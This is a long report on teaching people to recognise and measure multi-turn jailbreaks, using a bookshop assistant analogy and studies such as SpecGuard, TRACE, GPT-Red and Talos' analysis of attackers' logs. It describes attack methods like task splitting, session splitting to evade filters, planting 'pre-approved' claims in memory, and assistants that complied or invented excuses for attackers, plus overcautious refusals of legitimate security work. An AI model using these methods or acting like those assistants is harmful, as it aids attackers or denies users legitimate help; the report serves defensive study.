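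Human graders generally agree fairly well when the criteria are clear. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), two annotators reached a kappa of 0.80 on the replies they both labelled. *ATTCK-R* (2026) reports 0.73 on 300 conversations, but only after merging mild and severe violations into one category, because the boundary between them was too subjective to grade reliably. For *Jailbreak Distillation*, three experts gave identical labels to 91 of 100 conversations, though they judged only the last reply in each.

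Model judges can come close to this. The *Jailbreak Distillation* judge matched the experts' majority on 98 of the 100 conversations, and three automated evaluators combined in *AI Security Leaderboard* agreed with people on 89% of 600 attempts. But these averages don't show which replies the judges get wrong. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) had a model grade each reply five times and asked a person to label a sample. The person agreed with the model 79% of the time when the five grades were unanimous, but when the grades split, the kappa between person and model was 0.01, about what chance would produce.

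The person gave the same label as before on 93% of the replies they relabelled later, so they weren't simply careless. An organiser with little staff time could therefore run the judge several times on each conversation and have a person read those where its verdicts differ, plus a small random sample of the rest.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* is much more pessimistic about model judges. It compares their verdicts with 6,642 human labels and finds that their accuracy often falls close to chance when the attack, the target or the topic changes. However, the sample contained only replies that another automatic judge had already counted as successes. This excluded plain refusals, which are easy to grade, so the result applies to doubtful cases and not to the conversations in a typical class.

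Judges can err in either direction. *A Coin Flip for Safety* finds that judges often count harmless replies as successes, while the person in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* found more breaches than the automated graders did. False successes are a particular problem under the multi-turn rule, because one is enough to make the whole attempt count as a success. If a judge wrongly counts 2% of harmless replies as successes and its errors are independent, a ten-turn conversation with only harmless replies has an 18% chance of being scored as a success.

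Breaking the judgement into parts seems to help. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) compared six automated evaluators with human labels. The best, JADES, divides a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each. It agreed with people on 92.3% of replies in one dataset. StrongREJECT, which first checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the reply is, reached 89.5%.

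An evaluator that gave one overall verdict did worse than JADES. On a second dataset, which contained no refusals, it was right 85.5% of the time, but about a third of the replies it counted as successes were failures. The same team made JADES and the first dataset, which could have favoured JADES, but it led on the second too. A similar rubric for the library could score separately whether the assistant confirmed the guest's nationality, genre, latest book and name, with most of the weight on the name.

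### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues say that a comparison of two success rates is fair only if both rates estimate the same kind of quantity and do so accurately. They illustrate the first condition with a medical analogy, in which a new treatment's two-year survival rate is higher than an old treatment's three-year rate. That difference doesn't show that the new treatment is better.

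Red-teaming studies have compared success rates based on different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine a study by Huang and colleagues in which a new method succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. The new method got 392 replies to each request and needed only one to work, while the older method got a single reply. If each reply had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed about 98% of the time. Similarly, a class with ten attempts per trainee will usually have more trainees who succeed than a class with five, even if the second class is more skilled.

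Each objective must also be something the application should refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about politics that another study had treated as forbidden, and found that only one clearly broke the AI provider's policy and two clearly didn't. In the library example, getting the assistant to name last year's guest shouldn't count as a success, because the assistant doesn't need to refuse that request.

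Judge error affects the second condition. If α is the true success rate, h the share of real successes that the judge catches and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then on average

measured rate = h × α + f × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems, and a judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured success rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge is stricter about what it counts as a success on the first system. It counts 76% of real successes and 16% of failed attacks as successes on that system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second.

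*ATTCK-R* estimates that its judge wrongly counts about 12% of failures as successes. At that rate, the judge would report, on average, 18 successes in the 150 attempts by the class of 30 even if nobody had succeeded. A class that gets mostly flat refusals would probably produce fewer false successes, but a low success rate from an unchecked judge is still weak evidence of anything.

Wan and colleagues show that evaluator errors can change which model appears more vulnerable. They ran eight evaluators on the same 1,040 replies from two older Llama models. A person labeled the attack successful on 4.2% of replies from the first model and 5.0% from the second, a negligible difference. One evaluator put the rates at 4.4% and 1.9%, partly because it missed fake news and fake reviews written by the second model. Another put them at 3.5% and 7.7%, mostly because it counted the second model's refusals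 as successful attacks when they mentioned bombs or weapons.

Scoring is difficult partly because many researchers never define what they are counting. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Many of the others took a definition from an earlier study or left the decision to the evaluator. One person produced all the human labels in Wan and colleagues' own experiment, so those labels are a reference point rather than ground truth.

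To compare this year's class with last year's, an organiser needs to keep the same objectives, target, number of attempts, turn limit and task sheet. The organiser also needs to recheck the judge against human labels whenever the target changes. A tool for reviewers to score conversations, like the one in Microsoft's original course, would make this easier.

With those labels, the organiser can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate as (measured rate − f) / (h − f). Suppose last year's and this year's classes both have a measured rate of 20%, and the judge correctly counts 90% of real successes in both years (h). Suppose also that it wrongly counted 5% of failures as successes last year and 15% this year (f), because the new model discusses forbidden topics at length while refusing. The true rates are then about 18% last year and 7% this year.

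## How are defenders taught to recognise the patterns?

A reviewer reading real customers' chats with the bookshop assistant has no task sheet to go by, and almost all of those customers only want a book. Her chance of spotting one who wants something else depends first on how much of the conversation she can see.

### What a defender can see

Li and colleagues sort multi-turn jailbreaks by how the adversary organises intent. They also distinguish three observation scopes. At turn scope, a defender sees the current message and reply. At session scope, she sees the whole conversation. At cross-session scope, she can link several conversations and read them together.

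| Observation scope | What the bookshop's reviewer sees | Sequences that become visible |
|---|---|---|
| One turn | A request for the staff discount code | Direct requests, and sequences that end in an open one |
| One session | The friendly exchanges about discounts that led up to the request | Dialogue escalation and most strategy refinement |
| Linked sessions | One customer asking for the season in one chat and the number in another | Session splitting and trajectory branching |

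At turn scope, a simple filter could still flag the last message in the bookshop sequence, because it contains an outright request for the code. But a new employee who has forgotten the code might type the same words, and only the earlier turns help the reviewer tell the two cases apart.

A reviewer needs more than a record of every chat to have cross-session scope. For branching, she has to know which chats have the same target, because each can look ordinary by itself. For splitting, she also has to combine the partial answers, since neither the season nor the number alone is the code. Li and colleagues drew these conclusions from analysis and did not test any monitor on linked sessions.

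Linking conversations also requires an identifier, such as an account or an internet address. Everyone using a public library's computers may share one address, and one person can open several accounts. A bookshop that lets visitors chat anonymously may have no reliable way to link their conversations.

With a wider scope, the defender can still act before the conversation ends. Li and colleagues suggest updating a risk estimate after each turn and calling in a reviewer once it passes a set level. They also want monitors to report the earliest point at which the objective could be identified. Instructors can likewise ask trainees to name the first turn at which they could reasonably have recognised it.

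### What attackers' own logs look like

In August 2026, Biasini analysed attackers' prompt logs for Talos, Cisco's threat-research group. The logs, which coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex had left behind, give the best recent view of real prompt sequences across sessions. Talos could follow some projects through many sessions, which the owner of a single chatbot can rarely do.

The most elaborate example of task splitting was Hephaestus, a toolkit for breaking into networks. It divided the work among more than a dozen AI agents and 15 written playbooks, so no agent received the whole objective. Its instructions also used neutral verbs. Talos found little or no sign that the models resisted. Biasini attributes the toolkit's success to guardrails that evaluate each request separately.

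Another attacker, who ran a scam chatbot, used the assistant's persistent memory, which holds notes that the application supplies to the model in every new session. He stored a claim that all his targets were "pre-approved", so he never had to argue the point again. A reviewer who read only the messages of a later session would not see why the model was so permissive, and would also need the memory and configuration files.

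Most of the persuasion was crude. Attackers said they owned the equipment, or that the work was for a capture-the-flag contest or a bug bounty (a scheme in which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws). Their later messages often contradicted these claims. One man asked a model to build a tool for flooding servers with traffic, saying he was testing protection for his home network. He then mentioned Android televisions, and he seemed to control nearly 2,000 of them. The model objected only after it had supplied the basic tool.

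In a bulk-email project, the assistant first described the plan as "phishing-adjacent". When the operator replied that the recipients were his own former users, the assistant dropped its objection. The mailing lists' names pointed to other companies, but the assistant invented an innocent explanation that the operator had not offered.

Both cases suggest an exercise in which the trainee writes down every claim the user makes about himself and his purpose, then checks each one against the user's later statements and requests. For example, a customer messaging the bookshop might say that he works there and later ask where the shop is.

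Honest people make the same claims. Talos found one workspace that listed exactly which computers a bug-bounty programme allowed its owner to test, and Biasini judged that the owner appeared to be a legitimate researcher. Treating every mention of authorisation as a warning sign would flag him too. The logs show that splitting happens, but they come from people careless enough to leave them behind, so they don't show how common it is or what more careful attackers do.

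### Replaying and labelling transcripts

A trainee who has just attacked the bookshop assistant can reread her own conversation as a defender. She knows what each message was for, so she can check its label against her intention, which nobody can do with a stranger's chat. The drawback is hindsight, because the first question about novels starts to look suspicious once she knows that the fifth message asks for the code.

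Covering up the later turns reduces this problem. The trainee reads one turn at a time and, before uncovering the next, records whether she would flag the conversation. *TRACE* uses a similar method to train a model to defend itself, turning a seven-turn conversation into seven examples that each end at a different user message. Trainees should also swap transcripts, because someone who reads only her own attacks won't learn to recognise the patterns other people use.

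A class needs a shared vocabulary to label turns by function. TRACE uses eleven cues, drawn partly from research on persuasion, and the class could adopt them unchanged.

| Cue | What the user does | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional pressure | Invokes distress or urgency | Says a birthday present depends on the discount |
| Rapport-building | Invests in friendliness before asking | Praises the assistant's taste in novels |
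| Authority claim | Presents a job or rank as permission | Says he manages the library |
| Academic pretext | Presents the request as research | Says she is studying how shops set discounts |
| Gradual escalation | Narrows the subject step by step | Moves from customer discounts to staff discounts |
| Task splitting | Divides the objective into small questions | Asks for the guest's genre, then nationality |
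| Semantic proxy | Approaches through a related subject | Asks which author's books the library has just ordered |
| Hypothetical framing | Puts the request inside a story or role | Proposes a play about a talkative librarian |
| Normalisation | Treats the request as routine | Says that everyone knows the code anyway |
| Refusal exploitation | Uses earlier replies to keep pushing | Reminds the assistant of what it has already explained |
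| Obfuscation | Hides the request in a code or hidden instruction | Asks for the name as a number puzzle |

In the bookshop sequence, the first turn has no cue, and the second probably has none. The third narrows the subject to staff discounts, and the fourth combines normalisation with an appeal to the assistant's earlier words. A trainee who flags the conversation at the first turn is guessing, even though she turns out to be right.

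The trained TRACE model shows the same gradual build-up. In multi-turn attacks, it flagged at least one cue on 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns. In benign conversations, the figure stayed near zero throughout. The study put harmless requests on sensitive subjects in a separate category, so this result gives little indication of how often the model would flag a novelist who spends seven turns asking how a character might be poisoned.

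Before the model decides what to do, TRACE also has it set out a benign and a hostile interpretation and score the plausibility of each from 1 to 10. The idea comes from a method for intelligence analysts that Richards Heuer described in a book published by the CIA. Analysts compare rival explanations and look for evidence that distinguishes between them.

A reviewer can write down the benign and hostile interpretations of a conversation. After the third bookshop turn, the user could be a new employee who wants to know whether last season's code still works, or a customer finding out what the assistant will discuss. Both interpretations fit the message equally well, so rereading it more suspiciously won't help, but checking whether the person is logged in as staff might.

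### Does a list of patterns help the reader?

Few studies have tested whether a vocabulary like this improves recognition. The closest test used conversations from the Sapienza challenge, in which students attacked an Italian language model. Giarrusso and colleagues showed GPT-5 only the user's messages from 91 of the successful attacks and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak, once with their list of techniques in its instructions and once without.

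It detected 65.9% of the attempts without the list and 78.0% with it. It detected 58 attempts both times and missed 18 both times. The list turned 13 misses into detections and 2 detections into misses. If the list had made no difference, a split as uneven as 13 to 2 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

Identifying the technique was much harder. In a separate test, GPT-5 was given each conversation without the assistant's last reply and had to name the techniques likely to make the assistant comply. Average recall, the share of the techniques present that it named, rose only from 0.22 to 0.26 for broad families such as persuasion or role play, and rose from 0.14 to 0.20 for more specific techniques. GPT-5 could often detect that something was wrong without identifying the technique in the researchers' terms.

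The first result has a serious gap because Giarrusso and colleagues report no benign conversations in the test. A reader who answered "jailbreak" every time would have scored 100%. The data therefore don't show whether the list helped GPT-5 to recognise attacks or only made it more suspicious of everything.

They also left out the tasks about breaking arbitrary rules and extracting hidden words, because judging malicious intent in those tasks is subjective. The library and bookshop examples are tasks of that kind. The reader was also a model, GPT-5, and a person might find a list of techniques more helpful than it did, or might start to see the listed patterns everywhere.

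The low recall is a reason not to grade reviewers mainly on whether they choose the "correct" family. If a reviewer writes that the customer keeps returning to the code after changing the subject, a colleague can act on that even if she assigns it to the wrong family.

### From an alert to a repair

A reviewer often starts from an alert. *Defender for AI services* (Swift, 2025) describes a Microsoft workshop that teaches people, including security analysts, engineers and red-teamers, to handle alerts from the company's own monitoring product. Participants set up a practice application in an isolated account and run a program that triggers alerts for a jailbreak attempt, a prompt containing a phishing link, and access by what looks like an automated tool.

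For each alert, participants read the evidence, the severity and the identifiers, and save the text that triggered it. They then look for connections to the same user, the same network address or earlier incidents. A reviewer could use this step to move from one session to several. For example, if the bookshop's alert includes a customer number, she can search for that customer's other chats.

Next, they apply the smallest control that deals with the problem and rerun the scenario to check that it works. If it does, they add the change to the organisation's standard set-up so that later deployments include it. Microsoft's video course also moves from attack to defence.

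Suppose the bookshop adds a filter that blocks any reply containing the discount code. Repeating the five-turn sequence shows that the filter stops that particular attack. A good class would then split the request across two chats, which gets past the filter because neither reply contains the whole code. It would also run some ordinary conversations to check that the assistant can still mention customer discounts, since losing that ability would be worse than the leak.

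Swift compares the simulated alerts to the harmless test file companies use to check that their antivirus software is running. The comparison is fair, since the alerts confirm that the alarm works and let people practise the procedure. But the workshop's jailbreak alert concerns a single prompt, so it doesn't teach anyone to recognise a sequence of prompts. Every alert also comes from an attack the participants launched themselves, so they never have to decide whether an alert is false, which would take up most of a real reviewer's time.

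### Patterns written as rules

An experienced reviewer may sense that a conversation is going wrong without being able to explain why. In *SpecGuard*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to define such patterns precisely enough for a computer to check. Their system reduces each turn to simple facts, then looks for forbidden combinations of them.

SpecGuard uses 15 facts about a conversation. Six describe the user's message, such as whether it asks to continue or makes an earlier request more specific. Seven describe the reply, such as whether it gives partial help, names a method or effectively refuses. The other two summarise the history. No fact states that the conversation is a jailbreak, because the rules would then only repeat a judgement made elsewhere.

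There are ten rules. Four concern a single turn, and six concern two turns in a row. Every rule requires substantive help from the assistant, so a suspicious request can't trigger an alarm by itself. One of the rules covers partial help that the user then builds on:

F(P ∧ X((C ∨ E) ∧ H)).

F means "at some turn" and X means "in the next turn". P means that the assistant gave partial help, C that the user asked it to continue, and E that the user asked for something more specific. H means that the assistant gave substantive, detailed help and didn't effectively refuse. The rule forbids partial help followed immediately by a further request that succeeds.

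The bookshop conversation shows how the rule works.

1. The assistant recommends a novel. P is false, so the monitor stays in its waiting state.
2. The assistant lists the customer discounts. These are public, so P is still false.
3. The assistant explains that the staff code changes every season. This is partial help, so P becomes true and the monitor is now armed.
4. The trainee builds on that answer, and the assistant agrees that it can talk about the code but adds no details. H is false, so there is no alarm. The agreement is itself partial help, so the monitor stays armed.
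5. The trainee asks for the code. If the assistant supplies it, E and H are both true and the monitor raises an alarm that cites turns 4 and 5. If the assistant refuses, H is false and the monitor returns to waiting.

SpecGuard can hold each reply back until it has checked the rules, in which case the customer would never receive the code. It can also check old conversations and report which turns and phrases matched. A reviewer can then dispute a specific step, for instance by arguing that P should have been false at turn 3 because the seasonal change is public knowledge.

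The bookshop is only an analogy, because the released version wouldn't detect a discount code. It finds facts with 52 text matchers, mostly word lists and patterns in English and Chinese, and its topics are harms such as violence and fraud. A bookshop would have to write its own matchers.

Requiring that the assistant has helped protects innocent customers, but it also means that someone who keeps asking for the code and is always refused breaks none of the rules. The shop may still want to know about him, so reviewers who are meant to find attempts as well as leaks need another rule for repeated refusals.

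Li, Chen and colleagues prove that the monitor applies its rules correctly to whatever facts it receives. The proof doesn't cover the step of extracting those facts from text, where most mistakes are likely to occur. A human reviewer with a checklist can likewise follow every rule and still misread what a customer meant.

### How well automated detection works

Li, Chen and colleagues tested SpecGuard on 10,075 conversations from three collections. It caught 98.4% of the unsafe conversations in the Chinese collection, 96.9% in the first English one and 90.7% in the second. It raised false alarms on 2.8%, 10.7% and 3.6% of the safe ones. Four existing guard models judged every turn separately, and the best caught 63%, 49% and 58% of the unsafe conversations. Those models mostly raised fewer false alarms, and more sensitive settings would have let them catch more.

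Most of SpecGuard's success came from the four rules about single turns. Adding the six rules about consecutive turns caught 25 more conversations in the Chinese collection, out of 1,981 unsafe ones. In the English collections they caught 172 more of 2,005 and 184 more of 1,680, and added only 19 false alarms between them. Reading across turns was therefore clearly useful in English, but many sequences became obvious in the exchange where the assistant finally gave the harmful help. (One of the single-turn rules also uses a fact about the history, so the division isn't perfectly clean.)

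*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) describes a system that scores a conversation after every turn and ends it when the score crosses a threshold. The defender sets the threshold according to the share of attacks she is willing to miss. Given n past attacks and a target share γ to stop, she chooses the least strict threshold that stops at least (n + 1)γ of them before a harmful reply appears. With 60 past attacks and a target of 90%, (n + 1)γ is 61 × 0.9 = 54.9, so the threshold has to stop at least 55 of the 60.

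With a threshold chosen this way, the system will stop a new attack in time with probability at least γ. This guarantee holds only if new attacks come from the same mix as the old ones. When the researchers calibrated on some attack strategies and tested on others, the system still met the target in most cases but not all. The guarantee also doesn't limit how often the system cuts off ordinary customers, so a system that ended every conversation immediately would satisfy it.

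The practical test is therefore the share of attacks that get through when the system wrongly ends 5% of benign conversations. Between 3.4% and 12.5% of program-written attacks got through. Among conversations built on human red-teamers' prompts, 19.8% got through with one version of the target and 47.2% with a more compliant one. The human set also used real people's benign chats, which may be harder to tell apart from attacks, so the human attackers may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a detector that does well against program-written attacks may do much worse against a class of trainees.

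TRACE builds the defence into the model that answers the user. Training reduced the average success rate of seven attack methods on a Llama model from 74.9% of objectives to 14.5%. The trained model still fully answered 93.3% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, about the same as before training. The next-best defence allowed 31.4% of attacks and answered only 53.1% of those requests. The harmless requests were single messages, so they don't show how the model treats an innocent user over a long conversation.

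| System | Attacks | Harmless use |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard | Detected 90.7% to 98.4% | False alarms on 2.8% to 10.7% of conversations |
| Conf-Guard | 3.4% to 12.5% got through if simulated, 19.8% to 47.2% if based on human prompts | Wrongly ended 5% of conversations |
| TRACE | 14.5% succeeded, down from 74.9% | Fully answered 93.3% of sensitive requests |

These figures can't be used to rank the three systems because they come from different attacks and don't all measure the same thing. The TRACE figure measures whether an attack worked, while the SpecGuard figure measures whether the monitor noticed it, and a model can withstand an attack that the monitor misses.

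### Eighty true alerts and 999 false ones

Suppose the bookshop's assistant has 100,000 conversations in a month, and 100 of them contain a manipulation sequence. A detector that catches 80% of the sequences and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other conversations would correctly flag 80 conversations and wrongly flag 999.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation sequence | 80 | 20 | 100 |
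| Ordinary conversation | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

Only 80 of the 1,079 alerts are true, or about 7%. If d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and p the share of conversations that contain a sequence, then

share of alerts that are true = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p)).

Most alerts are false because p is so small. For half of them to be true, the detector's false alarm rate on ordinary conversations would have to be only about 0.08%.

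This problem is hard to see in the collections used to test detectors. In SpecGuard's first English collection, 55% of the conversations were unsafe, so about 92% of its alerts there were true. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, the bookshop would get about 97 true alerts and 10,700 false ones, so fewer than 1% would be true.

Giarrusso and colleagues argue that missing an attack is worse than blocking a benign prompt. That may be right for a filter that only makes a customer rephrase a question. The argument is harder to defend when a person has to read every alert, because 1,079 alerts at five minutes each would take about 90 hours.

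False alarms can also hurt the people the system is supposed to protect, because text about an attack can look much like text from an attacker. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* describes a "safety penalty" for security teams whose legitimate work sets off a model's safeguards. During a breach in July 2026, the main cloud model used by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, refused to analyse forensic data.

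### Training for a queue of mostly innocent people

Human review makes alerts more reliable, but perhaps less than one would hope. Suppose the bookshop's reviewers confirm 90% of the true alerts and wrongly confirm 5% of the false ones. They would confirm 72 real sequences and about 50 false alerts, so roughly two in five confirmed alerts would involve innocent customers. Another 28 real sequences would get through, 20 because the detector missed them and 8 because the reviewers dismissed the alerts. A confirmed alert is reason enough to change the discount code or look at the customer's other chats, but closing the account would need more evidence.

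Searching for linked chats helps because several alerts about one customer are usually stronger evidence than one. But multiplying the probabilities as if the alerts were independent would be a mistake. A crime writer who asks the bookshop about books on poison may set off the detector every week for the same innocent reason.

More than nine out of ten alerts that reviewers see on the job are false, but courses usually train them mostly on attacks. When a class replays its own attacks, every transcript contains a manipulation sequence, so a trainee who flags everything gets full marks. Instructors should mix in many ordinary conversations without telling trainees the proportion. They should also score missed sequences and false accusations separately, because when most conversations are ordinary, a trainee who flags nothing would still have high overall accuracy.

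The ordinary conversations should include some that are hard to tell from attacks. For TRACE, the researchers wrote 600 harmless conversations on sensitive subjects. They took requests that a model should answer and invented earlier turns leading up to them, so the conversations escalate as an attack would but have no forbidden objective. In a bookshop version, a new employee might ask about customer discounts, then staff discounts, and finally whom to ask for the code. Trainees who flag her have learned to recognise escalation but not to check whether it leads to a forbidden request.

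A realistic mixture contains few manipulative sequences, which can make them easier to miss. Experiments with simulated baggage screening have found that people miss more targets when targets are rare, partly because they get used to answering "no". A reviewer who hasn't seen a real sequence for a month may clear the next one out of habit, which is another reason to occasionally add staged sequences to her workload.

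Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes more reading than most courses allow. A trainee who clears 100 harmless conversations without a mistake could still have an underlying false-alarm rate of almost 3%. At the bookshop, that would mean up to 30 wrongly confirmed alerts a month. To show with 95% confidence that her rate is below 1%, she would have to clear about 300 in a row.

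## Why train people when automated attackers exist?

Programs can now write the messages of a manipulation sequence, revise them after a refusal and score the replies. In 2024 the case for training staff to do this work seemed clear, because people were much better at it than programs.

### Professional testers in 2024

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested four defences against experienced red-teamers, most of whom had already worked on at least three leading models before release. Each defence was a version of the same small Llama model with extra protection against harmful requests. The study came from Scale, the testing company whose scoring framework appeared earlier in this report.

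For each of 240 forbidden requests, a tester had 30 minutes in an ordinary chat window and could send any number of messages. If the tester got only part of an answer, a second tester tried without seeing the first one's work. A reviewer checked every claimed success. If the reviewer rejected one, a third tester tried, and a second reviewer checked the result. A reply counted as a success only if GPT-4o then also classified it as harmful.

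| Defence | People | Best single program | Six programs combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

The study is usually summarized as showing that people succeeded over 70% of the time against defences with reported single-digit success rates for automated single-turn attacks. In these tests, that description fits only LAT and CYGNET. People succeeded 51.7% of the time against RR, and automated attacks did well against DERTA. The 0% rates for automated attacks on CYGNET come from a paper by its developers, who may have used a different system prompt.

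The main objection is that the people had several turns and each program had one. About 92% of the successful conversations on these requests took more than one turn, so the gap may reflect the format more than human talent. Up to three people also worked on each request, while some of the programs had access to the model's internal workings, which the people lacked. Li, Han and colleagues acknowledge these differences and say they are not declaring human red teaming superior. They left out Crescendo, the automated multi-turn method closest to what their testers did, because nobody had released its code. Many automated multi-turn methods have since appeared, as the *SoK* survey shows.

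CYGNET held up better than RR against automated attackers but worse against people. The CYGNET figures have the weakness just mentioned, but they are a reason not to assume that a defence that stops automated attackers will stop people equally well.

Successful attempts took an average of 12.6 to 17.3 minutes, depending on the defence. For three of the four defences, the average was longer than IMDA's participants had for each task.

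Li, Han and colleagues released 537 of the successful conversations, containing 2,912 user messages, or between five and six per conversation. Each comes with the time it took, a label for its main tactic and the tester's comments on why they wrote it that way. The comments could help an instructor, but the release leaves out the model's replies, so a trainee can't use it to practise reading a refusal and deciding what to do next. They also require an application for access and allow only non-commercial research, which probably rules out using the data in a commercial course.

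### GPT-Red

OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a model that attacks other models, mostly by prompt injection, on 15 July 2026. It learned to do this through self-play, in which an attacker and several defenders train against each other. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a training round works.

1. The training software picks a scenario, such as an assistant reading someone's email, and a defending model.
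2. It tells GPT-Red which piece of text it may change and what it has to achieve, for instance making the assistant leak simulated private data.
3. GPT-Red tries drafts on the defender, reads the results and submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks throw out attacks that break the scenario's rules.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works. The defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the user's task.

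Attacks stop working as the defenders improve, so GPT-Red has to find new ones. In early runs with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow type of attack. Adding defenders with different weaknesses produced more varied attacks. OpenAI's earlier post *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes the same lack of variety in automated attackers, which often repeated known strategies or came up with new ones that didn't work.

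OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%. Both attacked GPT-5.1, an old model by then, in scenarios from a public contest in late 2025. GPT-Red had not trained on those scenarios. The human attackers were not novices as a group. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports more than 8,000 successful attacks from the contest, across 13 models.

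OpenAI's post describes the 13% as a share of scenarios, while Wallace and colleagues call it an average success rate, so it is unclear what the figure measures. The two can differ widely, as they did for the class of thirty trainees. GPT-5.5, with no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the people when it wrote a single attack without access to the target, and did much better once it could test drafts. Some of GPT-Red's lead therefore probably comes from being able to test and revise. Wallace and colleagues add that the result doesn't make GPT-Red universally better than people, who may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that it never tries.

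Comparisons between human and automated attackers can also be unfair to the humans. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a human attack counted as a success only if the target also completed the user's legitimate task, a condition the automated attacks did not have to meet.

The contest's biggest limitation for this subject is that it tested instructions planted in web pages, files and other content, not conversation. OpenAI included some multi-turn attacks in GPT-Red's training, but SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) reports that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over several exchanges, and that OpenAI said human testers would keep covering this gap.

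Not all automated attackers share GPT-Red's weakness in multi-turn conversations. The two programs in *SEMA-Auto* succeeded in about half of their multi-turn attacks on frontier models. If a company trains people only because it thinks programs can't hold a conversation, its reason may already be out of date.

Most companies can't use GPT-Red. OpenAI keeps it internal to keep its capabilities from real attackers, and training it took about as much computing power as OpenAI's reinforcement learning for a recent production model. A bookshop, for example, has to choose between people and the tools it can get.

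### Programs that solve the teaching labs

One such tool is PyRIT. Microsoft supplies a notebook (a document that mixes explanations with runnable code) that uses PyRIT to solve the inflation lab and the other multi-turn labs, and a second notebook for the two password-file labs. Together, the notebooks can automate seven of the twelve labs. The labs on extracting a secret word and editing a web page have no notebook.

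A person still has to type the objective into the notebooks. The hardest guardrail lab has a notebook, but that doesn't show how often the notebook succeeds. Even so, a trainee could use the notebooks to complete the multi-turn part of the course without writing a single message.

An instructor could have the class attempt the inflation lab by hand, then run the notebook and read the program's conversation with its verdict hidden. Trainees would decide for themselves whether the assistant really swore and which reply made the difference, then compare their answer with the program's.

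### What US$20,000 buys

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, September 2026) gives an unusually clear account of what expert testers cost. The paper presents a defence that turns untrusted text into an image before the model reads it. To test the defence, the researchers hired seven experts through a specialist company for a total of 144 hours, at a cost of about US$20,000. The experts submitted 2,894 attack strategies, of which 386 worked on at least one model.

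| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Cost per hour | about $139 |
| Strategies per hour | about 20 |
| Share that worked on at least one model | 13% |
| Cost per working strategy | about $52 |

These experts planted instructions in the data that a banking assistant reads and submitted a new strategy about every three minutes. A multi-turn conversation takes longer. At the same hourly rate, the successful conversations in Scale's study would have cost roughly $29 to $40 each in the tester's time, excluding failed attempts and reviewers. The $52 figure includes failed attempts, so it isn't directly comparable.

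Automated attacks also cost money to run, and Zhang, Baroian and colleagues limited one of their automated searches to 25 tasks to save money. Their results are more useful for showing what each approach adds. Without the image defence, the experts' strategies worked on 47.6% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.4 mini, 19.0% with GPT-5.5 and 14.3% with Claude Opus 4.7. Adding the attacks from two automated methods raised the figure for GPT-5.4 mini to 83.3% but left the other two unchanged.

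The experts' attacks thus accounted for the whole measured success rate on the two stronger models. However, the programs had developed their attacks against GPT-5.4 mini and other smaller or cheaper models, while the experts had worked on the stronger ones directly. The paper also describes the combined test as covering 45 tasks instead of 42. These results don't establish that strong models need human attackers, but on GPT-5.4 mini the programs clearly found a lot that the experts had missed.

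### The case that manual skill is now a minor part

OpenAI makes much of the case for automation, although it doesn't accept the strongest conclusion. It says that human exercises take a long time to design and run, which limits how quickly it finds new failures. It also says that they can't produce enough varied attacks to train a model on. Ordinary companies have a similar problem on a smaller scale. If the bookshop rewrites its system prompt every Friday, a program can repeat 500 conversations over the weekend. A class of trainees couldn't get through that many, and the repetition would soon bore them.

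Human attacks also become outdated. Wallace and colleagues replayed human attacks from the 2025 contest against GPT-5.6, and none worked. GPT-Red, which devised new attacks in the same scenarios, still succeeded in under 4% of attempts. People might also have succeeded with new attacks, but a company can rerun an adaptive program on each new model far more easily than it can reassemble its experts.

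For known kinds of failure, where a company can state exactly what an automated attacker should look for, it plausibly needs only a few specialists to run the tools. Teaching everyone else to manipulate a chatbot by hand may then be a poor use of their time.

### The case that people are still needed

Someone has to decide what counts as a failure. OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a vending machine in its office, run by an AI agent that talks to customers. GPT-Red got the agent to sell an expensive item for 50 cents, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and to cancel another customer's order. People had chosen those three objectives, described the system to GPT-Red and given it a simulation to practise on. A person who knew the customers might have added a fourth objective, such as getting the agent to reveal what a colleague had been buying.

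People also write the instructions for automated attacks, and Feffer and colleagues found that the wording changes how well the attacks work. Model judges do well on clear cases, but people still need to check the doubtful ones. In Scale's study, GPT-4o as a judge often accepted partial answers or harmful text unrelated to the request. In the replay of old attacks against GPT-5.6, the automatic grader recorded one success, which a person found to be an error.

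Scale's testers noticed problems that a success rate would not have shown. One found that a defence could make the model respond with gibberish to a harmless question about what doctors do, because the answer would mention disease. Another tested several of the defences and wouldn't want to use any of them. The developers could have caught some of this with an automated test of harmless questions, but only if someone had thought to include one about doctors.

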